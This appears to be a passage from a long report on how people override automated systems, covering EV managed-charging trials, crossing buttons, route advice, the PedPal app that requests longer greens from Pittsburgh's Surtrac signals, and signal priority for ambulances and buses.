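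The €1 charge had no observable effect on behaviour in the Dutch trial. Only 11 of the 48 respondents with the financial incentive said they had considered it when deciding whether to override, and eight of those 11 never overrode. This is weak evidence about prices in general, because a household had to override three times in a month before it lost anything.

Although they hardly used the button, most of the participating households strongly wanted it, which is harder to fit into the model. Participants rated eight statements about controlled charging from 1 to 7, and the average was a little above 5. The highest-rated statement, at 6.25, was that they wanted to be able to interrupt it at all times. Almost half of the 20 people interviewed called the override essential to their taking part, and one would not have joined without it.

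The override button probably worked as insurance. Drivers may agree to slow charging only because they can override it in an emergency. An operator that removed a rarely used button to save money could therefore lose participants who had never pressed it.

However, the participants were unusual. They had all volunteered, and of the 103 who gave their details, 98 were men and 79 drove a Tesla Model S or X, whose batteries are large enough that a night of slow charging is usually not a problem. A driver with a small battery and a night shift might have used the button much more.

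### What happens when people do nothing

In the Dutch trial, households had their charging controlled by default. In a large American experiment, they had to opt in. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, in *If you build it, they may not come*, studied more than 12,000 households with electric cars served by Peninsula Clean Energy, a utility south of San Francisco. Some were invited to let an app choose when their cars charged, with the monthly payment for joining assigned at random.

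| Monthly payment | Share of households that enrolled |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| $5 | 2% |
| $20 | about 4% |
| $40 | 4.6% |

The highest payment was worth about 15% of a household's electricity bill, yet more than 95% of households did not join the managed charging programme. Those who joined had to activate managed charging each time they plugged in. They rarely did, and 20% never did. Because the programme controlled so few cars, it had no statistically significant effect on electricity use.

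Burlig and colleagues conclude that households prefer to control their own charging. That fits the Dutch wish for an override, but the experiment cannot show whether households disliked losing control or disliked the bother. A household that ignored the invitation may have decided that $40 a month was not worth giving up control, or may never have opened the email. Someone who enrolled but didn't activate the feature may have changed their mind or forgotten.

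Inertia is strong enough to affect whether people intervene. In *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging*, Gupta, Vreeland and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023 data on cars made by Rivian, their employer. In 72% of home charging, the car began to charge when the driver plugged it in, whatever the tariff or programme, and drivers actively scheduled fewer than 26% of sessions. Better timing within the hours when the cars were already plugged in would have saved the average owner an estimated $140 a year. These drivers lost money because they had left the car on its factory setting, not because they were protecting their control over it.

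Britain's CrowdFlex trials, led by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), allow a comparison between the two kinds of default. In summer 2025, more than 33,000 customers of the energy supplier OVO and the charger company Ohme took part in an "availability" trial. According to NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025), the companies paid most of them to plug their cars in more often and then shifted the charging automatically during 60 events. Customers did not know when an event was happening, but they could set a "ready-by" time, which the software had to meet.

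The trial also included two comparison groups of customers who had not signed up and received no payment. OVO controlled charging during the events for one group but not the other. When the grid needed less demand, the controlled group drew 24% less power than the other without its members doing anything.

In the "utilisation" trial of the same summer, more than 70,000 OVO customers had to opt in to each event and then change their household's electricity use. NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) gives opt-in rates of 36% to 41% when customers heard the day before, and 25% to 30% with two hours' notice. Text messages raised the rates a little. So most volunteers did not take part in a typical event when they had to act, even with a reward on offer.

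Participants had different tasks in the two trials, and letting a car charge at 3am is easier than rescheduling the laundry, so the default does not explain the whole difference. But effort was a large part of it. In the utilisation trials, 80% of participants shifted their electricity use by hand, and those with automation shifted about 30% more, according to NESO's *Ofgem Strategic Innovation Fund CrowdFlex Closure Report* (2026). *AI in Charge*, a field experiment on a tariff under which software controlled the charging, also supports this. It found that the tariff cut household demand at peak hours by 42%, a very different result from the one in California.

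The default rule on a street determines who has to make the effort to change it. If the leisure rule applies unless someone objects, the contractors have to find the button to override it. If the street stays open to vans unless residents activate the leisure rule, the parents have to do so, and on many sunny afternoons nobody would. The city would count few overrides under the first default and few leisure afternoons under the second, and neither number would show what people on the street as a whole wanted.

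Burlig and colleagues mention making managed charging the default to address low enrolment, but warn that a mandate would make people who dislike giving up control worse off. This concern is stronger for a public road, because residents cannot opt out of the street outside their homes as drivers can opt out of a charging scheme.

### Who left the British trial

The availability trial also recorded how many people dropped out, which is its closest measure to an override rate. Among OVO customers in the groups that received payments, 22.1% had left by the end of the 12 weeks, but so had 19.2% of those in the groups that had never signed up, so the departures are weak evidence that people were rejecting the trial. NESO attributes most of OVO's losses to customers who changed supplier or gave up their smart-charging add-on. In Ohme's paid groups only 7.9% left, perhaps because changing a charger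 is harder than changing an energy supplier.

Some customers left the trial without choosing to. After its data showed a jump in opt-outs in late August, OVO investigated and found that a technical fault had removed 725 customers in the paid groups from the add-on, and therefore from the trial. If the drop-out figures include all of them, the fault caused about 40% of the departures from those groups. NESO checked the removed customers' earlier behaviour and found no sign that they differed from those who stayed.

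Some people also stayed in despite losing interest. In the survey for NESO's *CrowdFlex Availability Summer Trial 2025* (2025), 80% of 6,923 respondents rated their experience as positive, but 18% said they had begun to lose interest. Of those losing interest, 38% kept forgetting to take part and 38% thought the incentives were not worth it. Among people who had also answered the survey after the previous winter's trial, the share losing interest doubled from 8% to 16%, although the rules had also become stricter in between. About a third of those who received the survey answered it, and they were probably keener than those who did not.

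The ready-by time lets drivers state a need in advance, so they do not have to override a decision that ignored it. Some respondents still found the companies' requests to relax it annoying. A parent with a school run could not wait until 10am for the car. On the leisure street, the equivalent would be a form that contractors could fill in each morning with the time they planned to leave. Those who knew about the form would then have no decision to override at 5pm.

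### Buttons at crossings

For decades, pedestrians have been able to make something like an override request by pressing the button at a crossing, which registers that someone is waiting. At some crossings the green figure appears only if someone presses the button, while at others it appears in every cycle regardless.

In 2004 *The New York Times* reported that more than 2,500 of New York City's 3,250 walk buttons no longer worked. The city had disconnected most of them when computers took over the timing of the lights, but it left the buttons on the poles and people kept pressing them. Their behaviour is easy to understand, because pressing takes little effort and the light always changes eventually, so a useless press seems to have worked. It also makes it harder to measure demand by counting presses.

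Even where the buttons work, the share of pedestrians who press them is a poor measure of how many want a green light. One press serves everybody at the kerb, so when one person in a group of ten presses, all ten may want to cross. Others cross in a gap in the traffic without pressing, and some press and then cross before the light changes. A more useful measure is the share of signal cycles with someone waiting in which nobody pressed, because the system missed the people waiting in those cycles.

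In *Pedestrian Push-Button Confirmation Increases Call Button Usage and Compliance*, Van Houten and colleagues (2006) tested crossing buttons that acknowledged a press. As the title indicates, more people used these buttons, and more waited for the signal. In the model's terms, confirmation raises p, because a pedestrian who gets no response may conclude that the button is broken and cross without waiting.

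A disconnected button should do the opposite once people find out about it. New Yorkers who learn that most of the buttons don't work have reason to doubt the several hundred that do, and to doubt any real control a city later installs on a leisure street. As a means of contesting a decision, a disconnected button is worse than no button, because people use it to complain and nobody receives the complaint. An operator can still defend it as harmless, or even as a comfort to people who are waiting.

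### Whether a little control makes people accept an algorithm

The Dutch interviews suggested that people accept an automated system more readily if they can override it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested a similar idea experimentally in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and earned more for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model or on their own judgement, and they knew the model made mistakes. Some could only use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them.

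People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and their own forecasts were more accurate as a result. Participants who could move a forecast by only a few points accepted the model about as readily as those who could change it more. In a further experiment, participants who could make changes were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the model again.

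This is good evidence that having some control is valuable in itself, apart from the changes people make with it. It is less certain that this applies to roads, because the participants were using the algorithm as a tool and could choose whether to adopt it. Pedestrians do not choose whether a traffic light controls their crossing, and its errors affect the person waiting and perhaps someone else in the road.

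If a very small control wins nearly as much acceptance as a large one, an operator who wants to avoid complaints has good reason to provide the small one. A button that shortens a pedestrian's wait by two seconds, for example, might calm people while the signal continues to favour cars. Acceptance is therefore a poor test of whether a control lets people contest the system's decisions. A better test would be how many of the people with good grounds for an exception actually got one.

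### Drivers and the "social route"

Drivers can ignore route advice, and the Code the Streets pilots in Amsterdam and Helsinki relied on this freedom. The app showed a short reason beside the "social" route, such as a running event that would fill part of the city with people, a Helsinki official told Cities Today. According to the AMS Institute, the organisers believed that drivers would choose a better route if they saw its effect on society and the environment.

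In Amsterdam, some drivers took the social route even though it was about a minute slower. Under the simple model, almost no drivers would do this, far fewer than the 40% reported in Helsinki, because the driver bears the delay and the children at the school get the benefit. Evidently some drivers count other people's interests in B. But the Helsinki figure does not show how many drivers would have avoided the school anyway, and people who try out such an app may be more public-spirited than the average motorist.

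The Dutch research organisation TNO (2016) evaluated an Amsterdam app for visitors to concerts and other large events, and found that people drove the recommended route on almost half of the trips. They followed it more often at later events, after the developers had improved the app. Many concertgoers changed where they parked on the app's advice, but few changed when they left home. *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* found that drivers in a field trial of another Amsterdam app tended to favour their habits and preferred routes over personal advice.

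These drivers departed from the system's advice far more readily than the Dutch households pressed their button. One likely reason is that the drivers had to act to follow the advice, whereas the households stayed under the system's control unless they acted. Another is that drivers already have a view about the best way home, while few people have one about the best hour to charge a car.

A driver who ignores route advice is not contesting it, and the parents at the school gate have no way to object to the driver's choice. If Amsterdam made the social route mandatory, the driver would have to justify any exception, which would give the parents some protection from bad ones.

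### Reading a low override rate

Suppose a city installs the controller on a leisure street and only 2% of households use it in the first summer. The evidence above suggests several reasons besides satisfaction why the other 98% might not have used it, so the traffic department could be wrong to report them all as satisfied.

Many people may not know there is anything to override. In the Dutch trial, 48% of respondents had not noticed that anyone was managing their charging. Although 87% knew about the override, 18% were unclear about how to use it. Near San Francisco, 15% of electric-car drivers did not know which electricity rate they were on, according to Peninsula Clean Energy's *EV Managed Charging Pilot Final Report*. Not noticing can be a success if the car is full by morning, but it is a failure when someone suffers from a decision and blames bad luck.

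Others may know about the control but think using it is pointless. A resident whose first three requests were refused will see almost no chance of success and stop asking, and the override rate will fall just as it would if the problem had been solved. Most drivers at the transparent charge point would have gone elsewhere if they disliked a decision, so an operator who counts only complaints would have missed them too.

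An operator needs more than the rate to distinguish between these explanations. It could tell a random half of the households about the button. If they then used it more than the other half, that would show that some households had not known about it. If people never try again after a refusal, although the same rule still affects them, that suggests resignation. The operator could also ask those who never pressed the button whether they had wanted to. The Dutch researchers did something close to this, and 84% of their survey respondents wanted to continue with managed charging, which gives some grounds for thinking that most of the non-users were content.

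Overrides can also mislead in the other direction. Some of the Dutch ones were tests or mistakes. The energy software company EnergyHub says in *How to enhance driver experience in EV managed charging programs* that some drivers opt out of managed charging without realising it, and that alerting them reduced opt-outs by up to 18%. The page promotes the company's services, but the problem is plausible wherever several controls overlap. One CrowdFlex participant could not tell whether the trial's app, the energy supplier's or the carmaker's would override the others.

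An accidental override at home deprives the grid of a few kilowatt-hours, but on the leisure street, a child leaning on the button could let a van into a road full of deckchairs. The controller could require a second press to confirm the request, and show clearly what is about to change and how to cancel it. This would add a few seconds to every genuine request, which hardly matters to a contractor facing a four-hour wait but may be too long for a pedestrian at a red light.

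## How a temporary override of an adaptive traffic signal works

PedPal is a phone app that lets pedestrians with disabilities ask a traffic light for enough time to cross. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it with federal money and tested it on public streets in Pittsburgh in 2018 and 2019, at junctions where an adaptive system called Surtrac controls the lights. An ordinary crossing button registers only that someone is waiting, while a PedPal request also includes how many seconds that person needs. Surtrac sends back an answer, and software grants or refuses the override without involving an official.

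### How Surtrac plans a green light

Each junction in Surtrac has its own computer in a roadside cabinet, and there is no central computer. *Connecting Pedestrians with Disabilities to Adaptive Signal Control for Safe Intersection Crossing* (Smith, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a planning cycle that restarts every second. The computer collects data from cameras, radar or loops in the road, and from pedestrian buttons where the junction has them. It predicts when vehicles from each direction will reach the stop line, then generates a timing plan that aims to minimise total waiting time. It sends the first step of the plan to the signal controller, which switches the lamps. It also sends a forecast of departing traffic to the next junctions down the road, so they can plan for vehicles their own sensors cannot yet detect.

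In a simplified example with invented numbers, two cars are waiting on a side street. Ten more cars on the main road will reach the junction in 10 seconds and take 20 seconds to pass through. A pedestrian wants to cross the main road and can do so while the side street has a green light, which must last at least 11.7 seconds.

If the side street goes first, the ten cars wait 1.7 seconds each, or 17 car-seconds. If the main road goes first, the two cars wait 30 seconds each, or 60 car-seconds. The side street therefore goes first, and the pedestrian crosses immediately. As at the school crossing, the calculation leaves out pedestrians' waiting time.

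*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) reports that Surtrac's first deployment, in Pittsburgh's East End, cut travel times by 25%, waiting times by over 40% and emissions by 21%. These figures come from a 2013 paper by the system's developers and do not measure how long pedestrians waited.

Another known weakness is that Surtrac cannot predict which way each approaching car will turn, so it plans for the average outcome. If ten cars will either all go straight on or all turn left, it may plan for five of each, even though that will not happen. *TuSeRACT* (2018) proposes sampling many possible outcomes instead, and reports much better results than Surtrac's on standard test problems.

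Adaptive control makes crossing harder for blind pedestrians because the length of the green changes from one cycle to the next. The intersection of Centre Avenue and Cypress Street, the main PedPal test site, had no audible signal and no button. A person who had learned by ear how long the light stayed green could not rely on it lasting that long the next time.

### One request, from kerb to kerb

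Suppose a man who walks slowly with a cane wants to cross Centre Avenue. As he nears the junction, his phone receives two kinds of message. One describes the layout, including the lanes, crosswalks and street names. The other gives which direction has a green light, how much time is left, and which direction comes next. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Safe Pedestrian Crossing System Design Document*, the junction broadcasts the layout once a second and the timing ten times a second.

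PedPal turns these messages into a short list, on the screen or in speech. In one example, Cypress Street is green with 12 seconds left to cross safely, and Centre Avenue is red. He picks Centre Avenue. The app then works out how long he needs:

T = L / v

where L is the width of the road and v is his walking speed. At 1.2 metres per second, a 14-metre crossing takes 14 / 1.2 = 11.7 seconds. He walks at 0.7 metres per second, so he needs 14 / 0.7 = 20 seconds, which is 8.3 seconds more. (The design document describes multiplying speed by width, but that would give the fastest walkers the most time, so it is presumably a slip.)

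The speed comes from his settings. He first chose a type of traveller, such as white cane, guide dog or wheelchair user, which set a default speed that he could adjust for icy weather or bad shoes. The formula doesn't include the time he takes to step off the kerb. If he usually needs three seconds to start, he needs 23 seconds in total and would have to enter a speed of about 0.6 to get them.

The app sends Surtrac a request with his chosen crossing and the 20 seconds. Surtrac then treats 20 seconds as the minimum green for that crossing and plans everything else around it. If heavy traffic on Cypress Street would have kept the light green for 30 seconds anyway, his request changes nothing. If Surtrac had planned only 12 seconds, the drivers on Centre Avenue wait eight seconds longer.

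A longer minimum can also delay the green. In the earlier example, a 20-second crossing would make the ten cars wait 10 seconds each, or 100 car-seconds. Letting the main road go first now causes less delay, at 60, so the slow walker gets enough time to cross but starts 30 seconds later than a faster walker would have.

Counting his wait would change the result only if a second of his time weighed more than about 1.3 seconds of a car's, since 60 + 30 × 1.33 = 100. Real signals have other limits that may prevent this, and the Pittsburgh tests did not cover it. For users who share their route in advance, the developers designed Surtrac to include the approaching pedestrian in its predictions "with appropriate weight relative to vehicle traffic", and someone has to choose that weight at design time.

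Surtrac's reply includes whether it has granted or rejected the request and how many seconds it has allotted, which can be fewer than he asked for. The number is essential because if the app announced only "extension granted" when he had received 16 of the 20 seconds, he would start crossing and still be about three metres from the other side when his time ran out.

If the override works, the phone shows that the next green light will be longer and counts down to it. When the light changes, the phone announces that the pedestrian can cross and counts down the seconds left. Any pedestrian signals at the junction show the same extended time, so everyone else crossing with him can use it too.

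### Why the timing of the request matters

Surtrac can easily accommodate a request that arrives before the green phase begins, because it can reserve the time before it commits to anything. Smith and colleagues therefore state that the system always grants such a request. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's design document, however, the system may have to reject an extension that would exceed the junction's maximum time.

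During a green, some of the time has already gone. Let t be the number of seconds since the light turned green and G the longest green that the junction allows. A simple version of the test is

t + T ≤ G

For a request made before the green starts, t is zero, so it succeeds as long as T is no more than G. Each second of delay after the green starts leaves less time to cross. The table uses a planned green of 25 seconds, a maximum of 35 seconds, and a pedestrian who needs 20 seconds.

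| When the request arrives | How long the green must last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the green | 20 seconds | Granted within the planned green |
| 3 seconds into it | 23 seconds | Cross now, no extension necessary |
| 10 seconds into it | 30 seconds | Granted with 5 extra seconds |
| 18 seconds into it | 38 seconds | Refused until the next cycle |

The last pedestrian has to wait but does not have to ask again, because Surtrac stores the 20 seconds and applies them when the crossing next turns green. The refusal delays the pedestrian by one cycle, which is annoying but much safer than a light that changes halfway.

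On a wider road of 30 metres, a pedestrian walking at 0.7 metres per second needs 43 seconds to cross. If the maximum is 35 seconds, no request can succeed, however early it arrives. The pedestrian needs a traffic island or a higher maximum, which only the operator can provide. The reply would not make this clear, because its status field has only two values, granted and rejected. A third value meaning "this crossing can never give you enough time" would let the app suggest another route and give the user specific grounds for a complaint.

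The override lasts for one green, after which Surtrac returns to its usual minimum. Surtrac makes a new plan every second, so it has no fixed timetable to catch up with, though it may have a longer queue to clear. Stronger interventions take longer to undo. When an emergency vehicle or train takes over a junction, the signals typically need several cycles to recover, according to *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of research on signals that learn their own timings. The review also cites evidence that SCATS, another adaptive system, can shorten the recovery. The PedPal researchers timed pedestrians but not drivers, so their results do not show how much the extra seconds delayed drivers.

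### The 2019 field test

Fourteen volunteers from Pittsburgh's disability community tested the second version of PedPal between 16 August and 11 September 2019. Nine had vision impairments, four had limited mobility and one had a hearing impairment. Each volunteer filled in a survey, practised on a simulated signal, and then crossed at some of the four test junctions with and without the app. The researchers varied the order of the trials and surveyed the volunteers again afterwards.

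Smith and colleagues compared crossings with and without the app for seven people with vision impairments. Their chance of waiting through a full signal cycle was 42% without the app and 23% with it. Total crossing time, from arriving at the corner to reaching the other side, was 8% shorter with the app.

Blind pedestrians often deliberately wait through a signal cycle to work out from the sound of traffic which direction has the green. The app made this wait less necessary by announcing the direction. A guide dog user in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Supporting Safe Intersection Crossing for Pedestrians with Disabilities* praised the app for "eliminating the need to interpret the cacophony of vehicular cues".

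The shorter waits are therefore good evidence that PedPal's information helped, but weak evidence that the override did. When asked about the best features, volunteers mentioned the countdown 12 times and the personal extension of crossing time three times. The people in the comparison crossed about a second faster without the app. The researchers saw them hurry, tense and unsure how long they had, whereas with the countdown they walked at a steady pace. To measure the value of the extra time, the team would have had to compare the full app with a version that provided the countdown but did not change the signal timing.

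The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only seven people. The trials without the app took place only at each volunteer's first junction, while the trials with it continued to a neighbouring one, so differences between the junctions may have affected the result. An eighth person with a vision impairment met heavy traffic and declined to cross without the app. That person had to be left out of the comparison, although the app may have mattered a great deal to them.

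In the study's 110 crossings with the app, staff had to step in six times because of technical faults and 12 times to protect the volunteer.

| Reason for the safety intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Veering outside the crosswalk | 6 |
| Aggressive drivers | 3 |
| Hearing "cross" when the app said "don't cross" | 1 |
| Avoiding a pothole | 1 |
| Not recorded | 1 |

Longer green lights would not have prevented any of the 11 recorded problems. One of them came from the override's spoken confirmation. A passing lorry can drown out the "don't" in "don't cross", so "wait" would have been safer. The trials without the app have no matching count, so the table cannot show whether PedPal made crossing safer. The volunteers thought it would, rating the likelihood at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

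These volunteers already crossed streets independently, and most were comfortable using an iPhone. None was under 26, and 12 of the 14 were white, in a part of the city with a large African-American population. The researchers left out people with cognitive disabilities because they expected that group to be the hardest to design for. The developers ran the trial themselves, and a company that grew out of the same university sells Surtrac.

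Part of the app was also simulated. The phone could not reliably detect which corner its user was standing on, so a researcher sent it that information by hand. Smith and Rubinstein (2021), in *Safe Intersection Crossing for Pedestrians with Disabilities*, call this a "Wizard of Oz" assumption. It does not invalidate users' reactions to the app, but the 5% rate of technical faults excludes corner detection, which was then the least reliable component.

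### More time for someone already in the road

A request from the kerb depends on a forecast of how fast someone will walk. People drop things, catch a wheel in a rut or tire halfway, so the developers also wanted Surtrac to extend the green while a person was still crossing. By 2019 they had shown this only in simulation, which assumed that the system knew exactly where the pedestrian was. On a real street, the phone's location was too inaccurate for this.

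Smith and Rubinstein returned to the problem with ultra-wideband radio, which Apple also uses in its AirTags and which measures short distances far more precisely than Bluetooth. A beacon stands at each corner. From its distance to the beacons, the phone gets d₁, how far the user has come, and d₂, how far there is to go. It then calculates

speed so far = d₁ / time since the green began

time needed = d₂ / speed so far

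and requests an extension if the time needed is longer than the time left.

The man with the cane has 20 seconds of green to cross 14 metres. After 10 seconds he has covered only 5 metres, so his speed is 0.5 metres per second. At that speed he needs 18 seconds for the remaining 9 metres but has only 10, so he is 8 seconds short. Timing starts when the light turns green, even if he hasn't started walking. A slow start therefore counts as slow walking, which errs on the side of safety.

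Average speed is slow to reflect a sudden stop. If a person covers 7 metres in the first 10 seconds and then gets stuck, their average speed one second later is still 0.64 metres per second, and the calculated extension is only two seconds. After they have stood still for four seconds, the extension is eight seconds. Smith and Rubinstein were therefore exploring ways to give recent movement more weight. No formula can predict when a stuck person will move again, so the extension also needs a limit and some way of warning drivers.

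The researchers tested the app with a simulated traffic signal and used iPhones in place of the beacons, because suitable beacons were not yet available. The app recognised the right corner within a second in all 10 attempts. At a true distance of 9.14 metres, the readings averaged 9.45 metres. The researchers expected interference at a real junction to make these results somewhat worse.

By October 2024, the team had added an alert for straying from the crosswalk, the most common safety problem in the field test. The phone vibrates once if the user drifts left and twice if they drift right. *PedPal Lite* (Smith, 2024) reports a successful laboratory demonstration of the alert with a simulated junction, but no street trial of it or of an extension during the crossing.

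The main aim of *PedPal Lite* was to make the app work without Surtrac, whose cost could deter many cities. In the new design, requests go to the ordinary signal controller through a small computer in the roadside cabinet. Users can still get a personal crossing time, but they lose the features that depend on continuous replanning, including extra time in the middle of a crossing. Smith and colleagues had expected this loss in 2019. Even this cheaper version needs a fairly modern controller, and the great majority of Pittsburgh's signals have older ones.

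A larger trial may come from California. Sacramento County (2024) proposed an app that would let people request more time at selected major junctions and find accessible routes. The plan covers 31 junctions, with a year of development and then a two-year pilot in an area with many elderly residents. Smith reports that the federal government chose the project for funding. A pilot of that size could show how often the system refuses requests and how much it delays everyone else, neither of which the Pittsburgh test measured.

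### How disabled pedestrians shaped the app

In October 2017, before the team had built anything, more than 20 members of Pittsburgh's disability community came to a workshop to hear about the project and say what they wanted from it. They included people from organisations for the blind and a school for the deaf. The team turned their answers into a list of 12 needs and eventually into 108 technical requirements. The team developed for the iPhone first because most of the potential users at a planning meeting preferred it.

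People who use a crossing every day know things about it that traffic engineers may not. Blind volunteers explained that even when the button worked, searching for it could make them lose their alignment with the crosswalk, and the green was over by the time they had lined up again. Sending the request by phone removed this problem.

Twelve people tried the first version in 2018, and nine of them returned the following year to try the second. One of the nine said the biggest improvement was that the second version worked. The first version required a bulky radio sleeve around the phone, and a software fault meant the sleeve had to be wired to the phone. The second version used the mobile phone network instead. The team also removed the buttons that users had to tap at the start and end of each crossing, enlarged the remaining ones, and let people choose how often they heard the countdown.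 Users had also asked for a countdown to the green light, which the developers added during the 2018 tests.

In 2019, people still wanted voice commands, help lining up with the crosswalk, and a version for a watch, since it is hard to hold a phone while pushing a walker. Powered wheelchair users already crossed quickly and saw little benefit for themselves.

The volunteers also helped design only the app, not Surtrac, the system it overrides. The workshop covered which features would be valuable on a phone, but not whether Surtrac should minimise total waiting time or how long the maximum green should be, although those choices determine how much the app can obtain.

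### Extensions with and without a request

PedPal was one of several apps of its kind. Viewpoint Vancouver's *There's an App for that* (2017) reported that the Dutch city of Tilburg was testing a smartphone app for older people at crossings. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the U.S. Department of Transportation, describes SmartCross, an app that can request more time for someone who has not finished crossing. It runs in the background, so the user does not have to take out a phone in the middle of the road. *Pedestrian Crossing App Enhances Accessibility and Safety* reports that Utah's signal operations team deployed a customisable app that supplements the audible cues at accessible signals.

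Other systems need no request. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a traffic light with a thermal camera that detects signs of restricted mobility, such as a white cane, and extends the green. The paper reports that crossing takes an average of 7.9 seconds longer for 95% of visually impaired pedestrians, and 2.7 seconds longer for 95% of people with a "mobility burden". The system gives the second group up to 3 extra seconds.

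Automatic detection helps people who have no smartphone or do not know that they can make a request, but only if their need is visible. Someone with a heart condition may walk at 0.7 metres per second without a cane that a camera could detect, and a person whom the system has misclassified cannot correct the error. An app lets people state their own need. The two methods would work well together, since the camera could cover most people by default and requests could cover those it misses.

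### The parts of a temporary override

In the Amsterdam design, contractors use a controller to get their van out of a leisure street. Geiser left this controller unspecified, but PedPal gives a fairly complete specification of one. Anyone designing an override of this kind has to settle seven things. The right-hand column is only an illustration of how they could be settled for the leisure street.

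| Part | PedPal at a crossing | A van on a leisure street |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | People with disabilities, through a proposed registration site | Anyone whose vehicle is inside the closed area |
| What can change | The minimum length of one green | Passage for one vehicle |
| Safety limits | The junction's maximum time | Walking pace, with someone on foot in front |
| Duration | One green | Ten minutes |
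| Confirmation | Granted or rejected, and the seconds allotted | An answer to the driver and a warning to the street |
| Return to the default | Surtrac resumes its ordinary minimum | The barrier closes behind the van |
| Record | Active users and the status of their messages | Time, reason and outcome, without a name |

PedPal uses whatever walking speed its user enters, so anyone could enter 0.3 metres per second to get a longer crossing time and hold up traffic. Smith and colleagues therefore doubted that the app should be freely available in an app store, and suggested checking eligibility before people could download it. That would deter misuse, but it would also exclude people with temporary injuries, such as a broken ankle, who would recover before their applications were approved. Giving everyone a short extension and registered users a longer one would exclude fewer people.

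A signal system can be more permissive in other ways if it limits what a request can change. A PedPal user can lengthen one green but cannot immediately turn the light red for an approaching car, so even a dishonest request does little harm. The same principle applies to much more powerful requests. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) cites a design in which emergency vehicles can change the lights as they approach, even if pedestrians have to wait longer, but a fixed minimum green gives people who are already crossing time to get out of the road.

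The override should end automatically. PedPal's extension expires when the green light ends, much as the Dutch charging override lapsed after some hours. An override that lasts until somebody cancels it is effectively a new rule, and people who arrive later won't know why it is in force. A fixed end also limits how long one person can lose out when two people's requests conflict.

Confirmation has to reach everyone who may act on the change. At a crossing, drivers get it from the ordinary signals. On the leisure street, a reply on the contractors' phone would not reach the children playing football in front of their van. Users also need to know when no reply will come. The app cannot detect this at a junction without PedPal equipment, so Smith and colleagues called for a register of equipped junctions. In the 2024 design, the app warns its user when the server is down. Without such a warning,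 a blind pedestrian might step out believing that the extra time was coming.

The record of requests is the least developed part. PedPal's server tracks who is active at each junction and whether they are waiting for a reply, which is enough to deliver messages but not to settle a dispute. Someone who had to run for the kerb would need a log showing the time of the request, the seconds requested, the seconds allotted and the reason for any shortfall. The log would also let the operator see if requests at the same crossing are refused every morning, and change the maximum. But a list of when and where disabled people cross the road is sensitive, and could put them in danger if someone misused it. The log can leave out names and give each user a number to quote, like the one on the sample sign, so that nobody else can trace where they walked.

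## How conflicting requests are settled

Almost every override changes the road for somebody else, so a system that accepts requests also needs a way to refuse them. For example, when contractors drive out of a leisure street, children playing there have to stop their game. Giving a pedestrian eight more seconds to cross takes that time from drivers on the other road.

When road users make conflicting requests, an AI system could rank them in advance, as cities already do for ambulances. It could also grant the request that causes less total delay, or give each person a limited amount of priority to use. An official could also decide. Ranking is common on real streets, while most of the evidence on weighted delay totals and rationing comes from simulations.

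### Ambulances and buses

Emergency vehicles rank highest. Under emergency-vehicle preemption, an approaching ambulance interrupts the normal signal programme and gets a green light once people on the cross street have had time to clear the junction.

The Federal Highway Administration cites a 71% fall in emergency-vehicle crashes in St. Paul, Minnesota, and an average cut of 70 seconds in Denver's response times. Both figures come from 1970s studies, and St. Paul's own fire chief wrote the St. Paul study.

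Teng, Kwigizile and colleagues (2010), in *The Impacts of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on Urban Traffic Speed*, measured how preemption affected other traffic in Las Vegas. They used GPS records from vans that carry disabled and elderly passengers as a stand-in for ordinary traffic. On streets that crossed the emergency vehicle's path, the average speed fell from 21.9 to 20.1 miles per hour, which adds three or four seconds per quarter mile. Traffic travelling in the same direction as the emergency vehicle slowed by a similar amount, and oncoming traffic showed no significant change. Speeds also varied more than usual, so some drivers were delayed much more than the average.

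The preemptions lasted 25 seconds on average, but the signals took another 198 seconds to return to their normal timing. FHWA cites research finding that the effects on side streets usually clear within one signal cycle. Both findings can be true if queues clear before the signals return to normal timing.

How often a signal is preempted matters more than any single preemption. Some Las Vegas signals had as many as 400 preemptions a week. At 223 seconds each, that would put a signal off its normal plan for almost 25 hours, or 15% of the week. People on a side street near a hospital may therefore be delayed far more than the citywide average.

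Buses have a lower rank. The usual reason for giving them priority, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal Priority*, is that one bus can hold many people. A bus normally gets a longer or earlier green, and the rest of the signal's cycle stays the same.

*Next-Generation Transit Signal Priority with Advanced Arrival Time Prediction* (Cesme, Barrios and colleagues, 2025) reports the best field evidence, which comes from Portland, Oregon, where software predicts a bus's arrival up to two minutes ahead. When the bus is 30 to 40 seconds away, a signal can hold the green or cut the conflicting phases short, but it always leaves pedestrians enough time to clear the road. If there is time before the bus arrives, the signal also gives people using the side-street crossing an extra turn. The extra turn helps bus passengers too, because half of the people walking to a bus stop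 have to cross the main road to reach it.

At major junctions, bus delay fell by 29 seconds, or 69%. Conventional American systems, which often have only ten seconds' warning, tend to save a bus less than three seconds per junction. The effect on motorists was marginal, and pedestrians and cyclists had no additional delay. City staff co-wrote the study, but it included the effect on other road users, which many evaluations of bus priority omit.

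A smaller pilot at nine Californian signals cut bus delay per signal by more than 30%. Orange County Transportation Authority's *Harbor Boulevard Pilot Innovative Transit Signal Priority Study* (2025) reports no "unacceptable impacts to general traffic". That is the operator's judgement, and someone waiting on a side street might have disagreed.

Ranks are quick to apply and easy to explain, but they don't account for how much each side stands to lose. For example, an empty bus that is running early outranks twelve full cars. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) notes that unconditional bus priority can increase delays for cars on conflicting routes. Ranks also cannot settle ties, so the system needs a further rule, such as first come, first served, when two ambulances approach from different directions.

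### Adding up everyone's delay

A system can avoid ranks by comparing the total delay that each choice would cause:

total = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d is the number of seconds a person loses, and w is how much each of those seconds counts.

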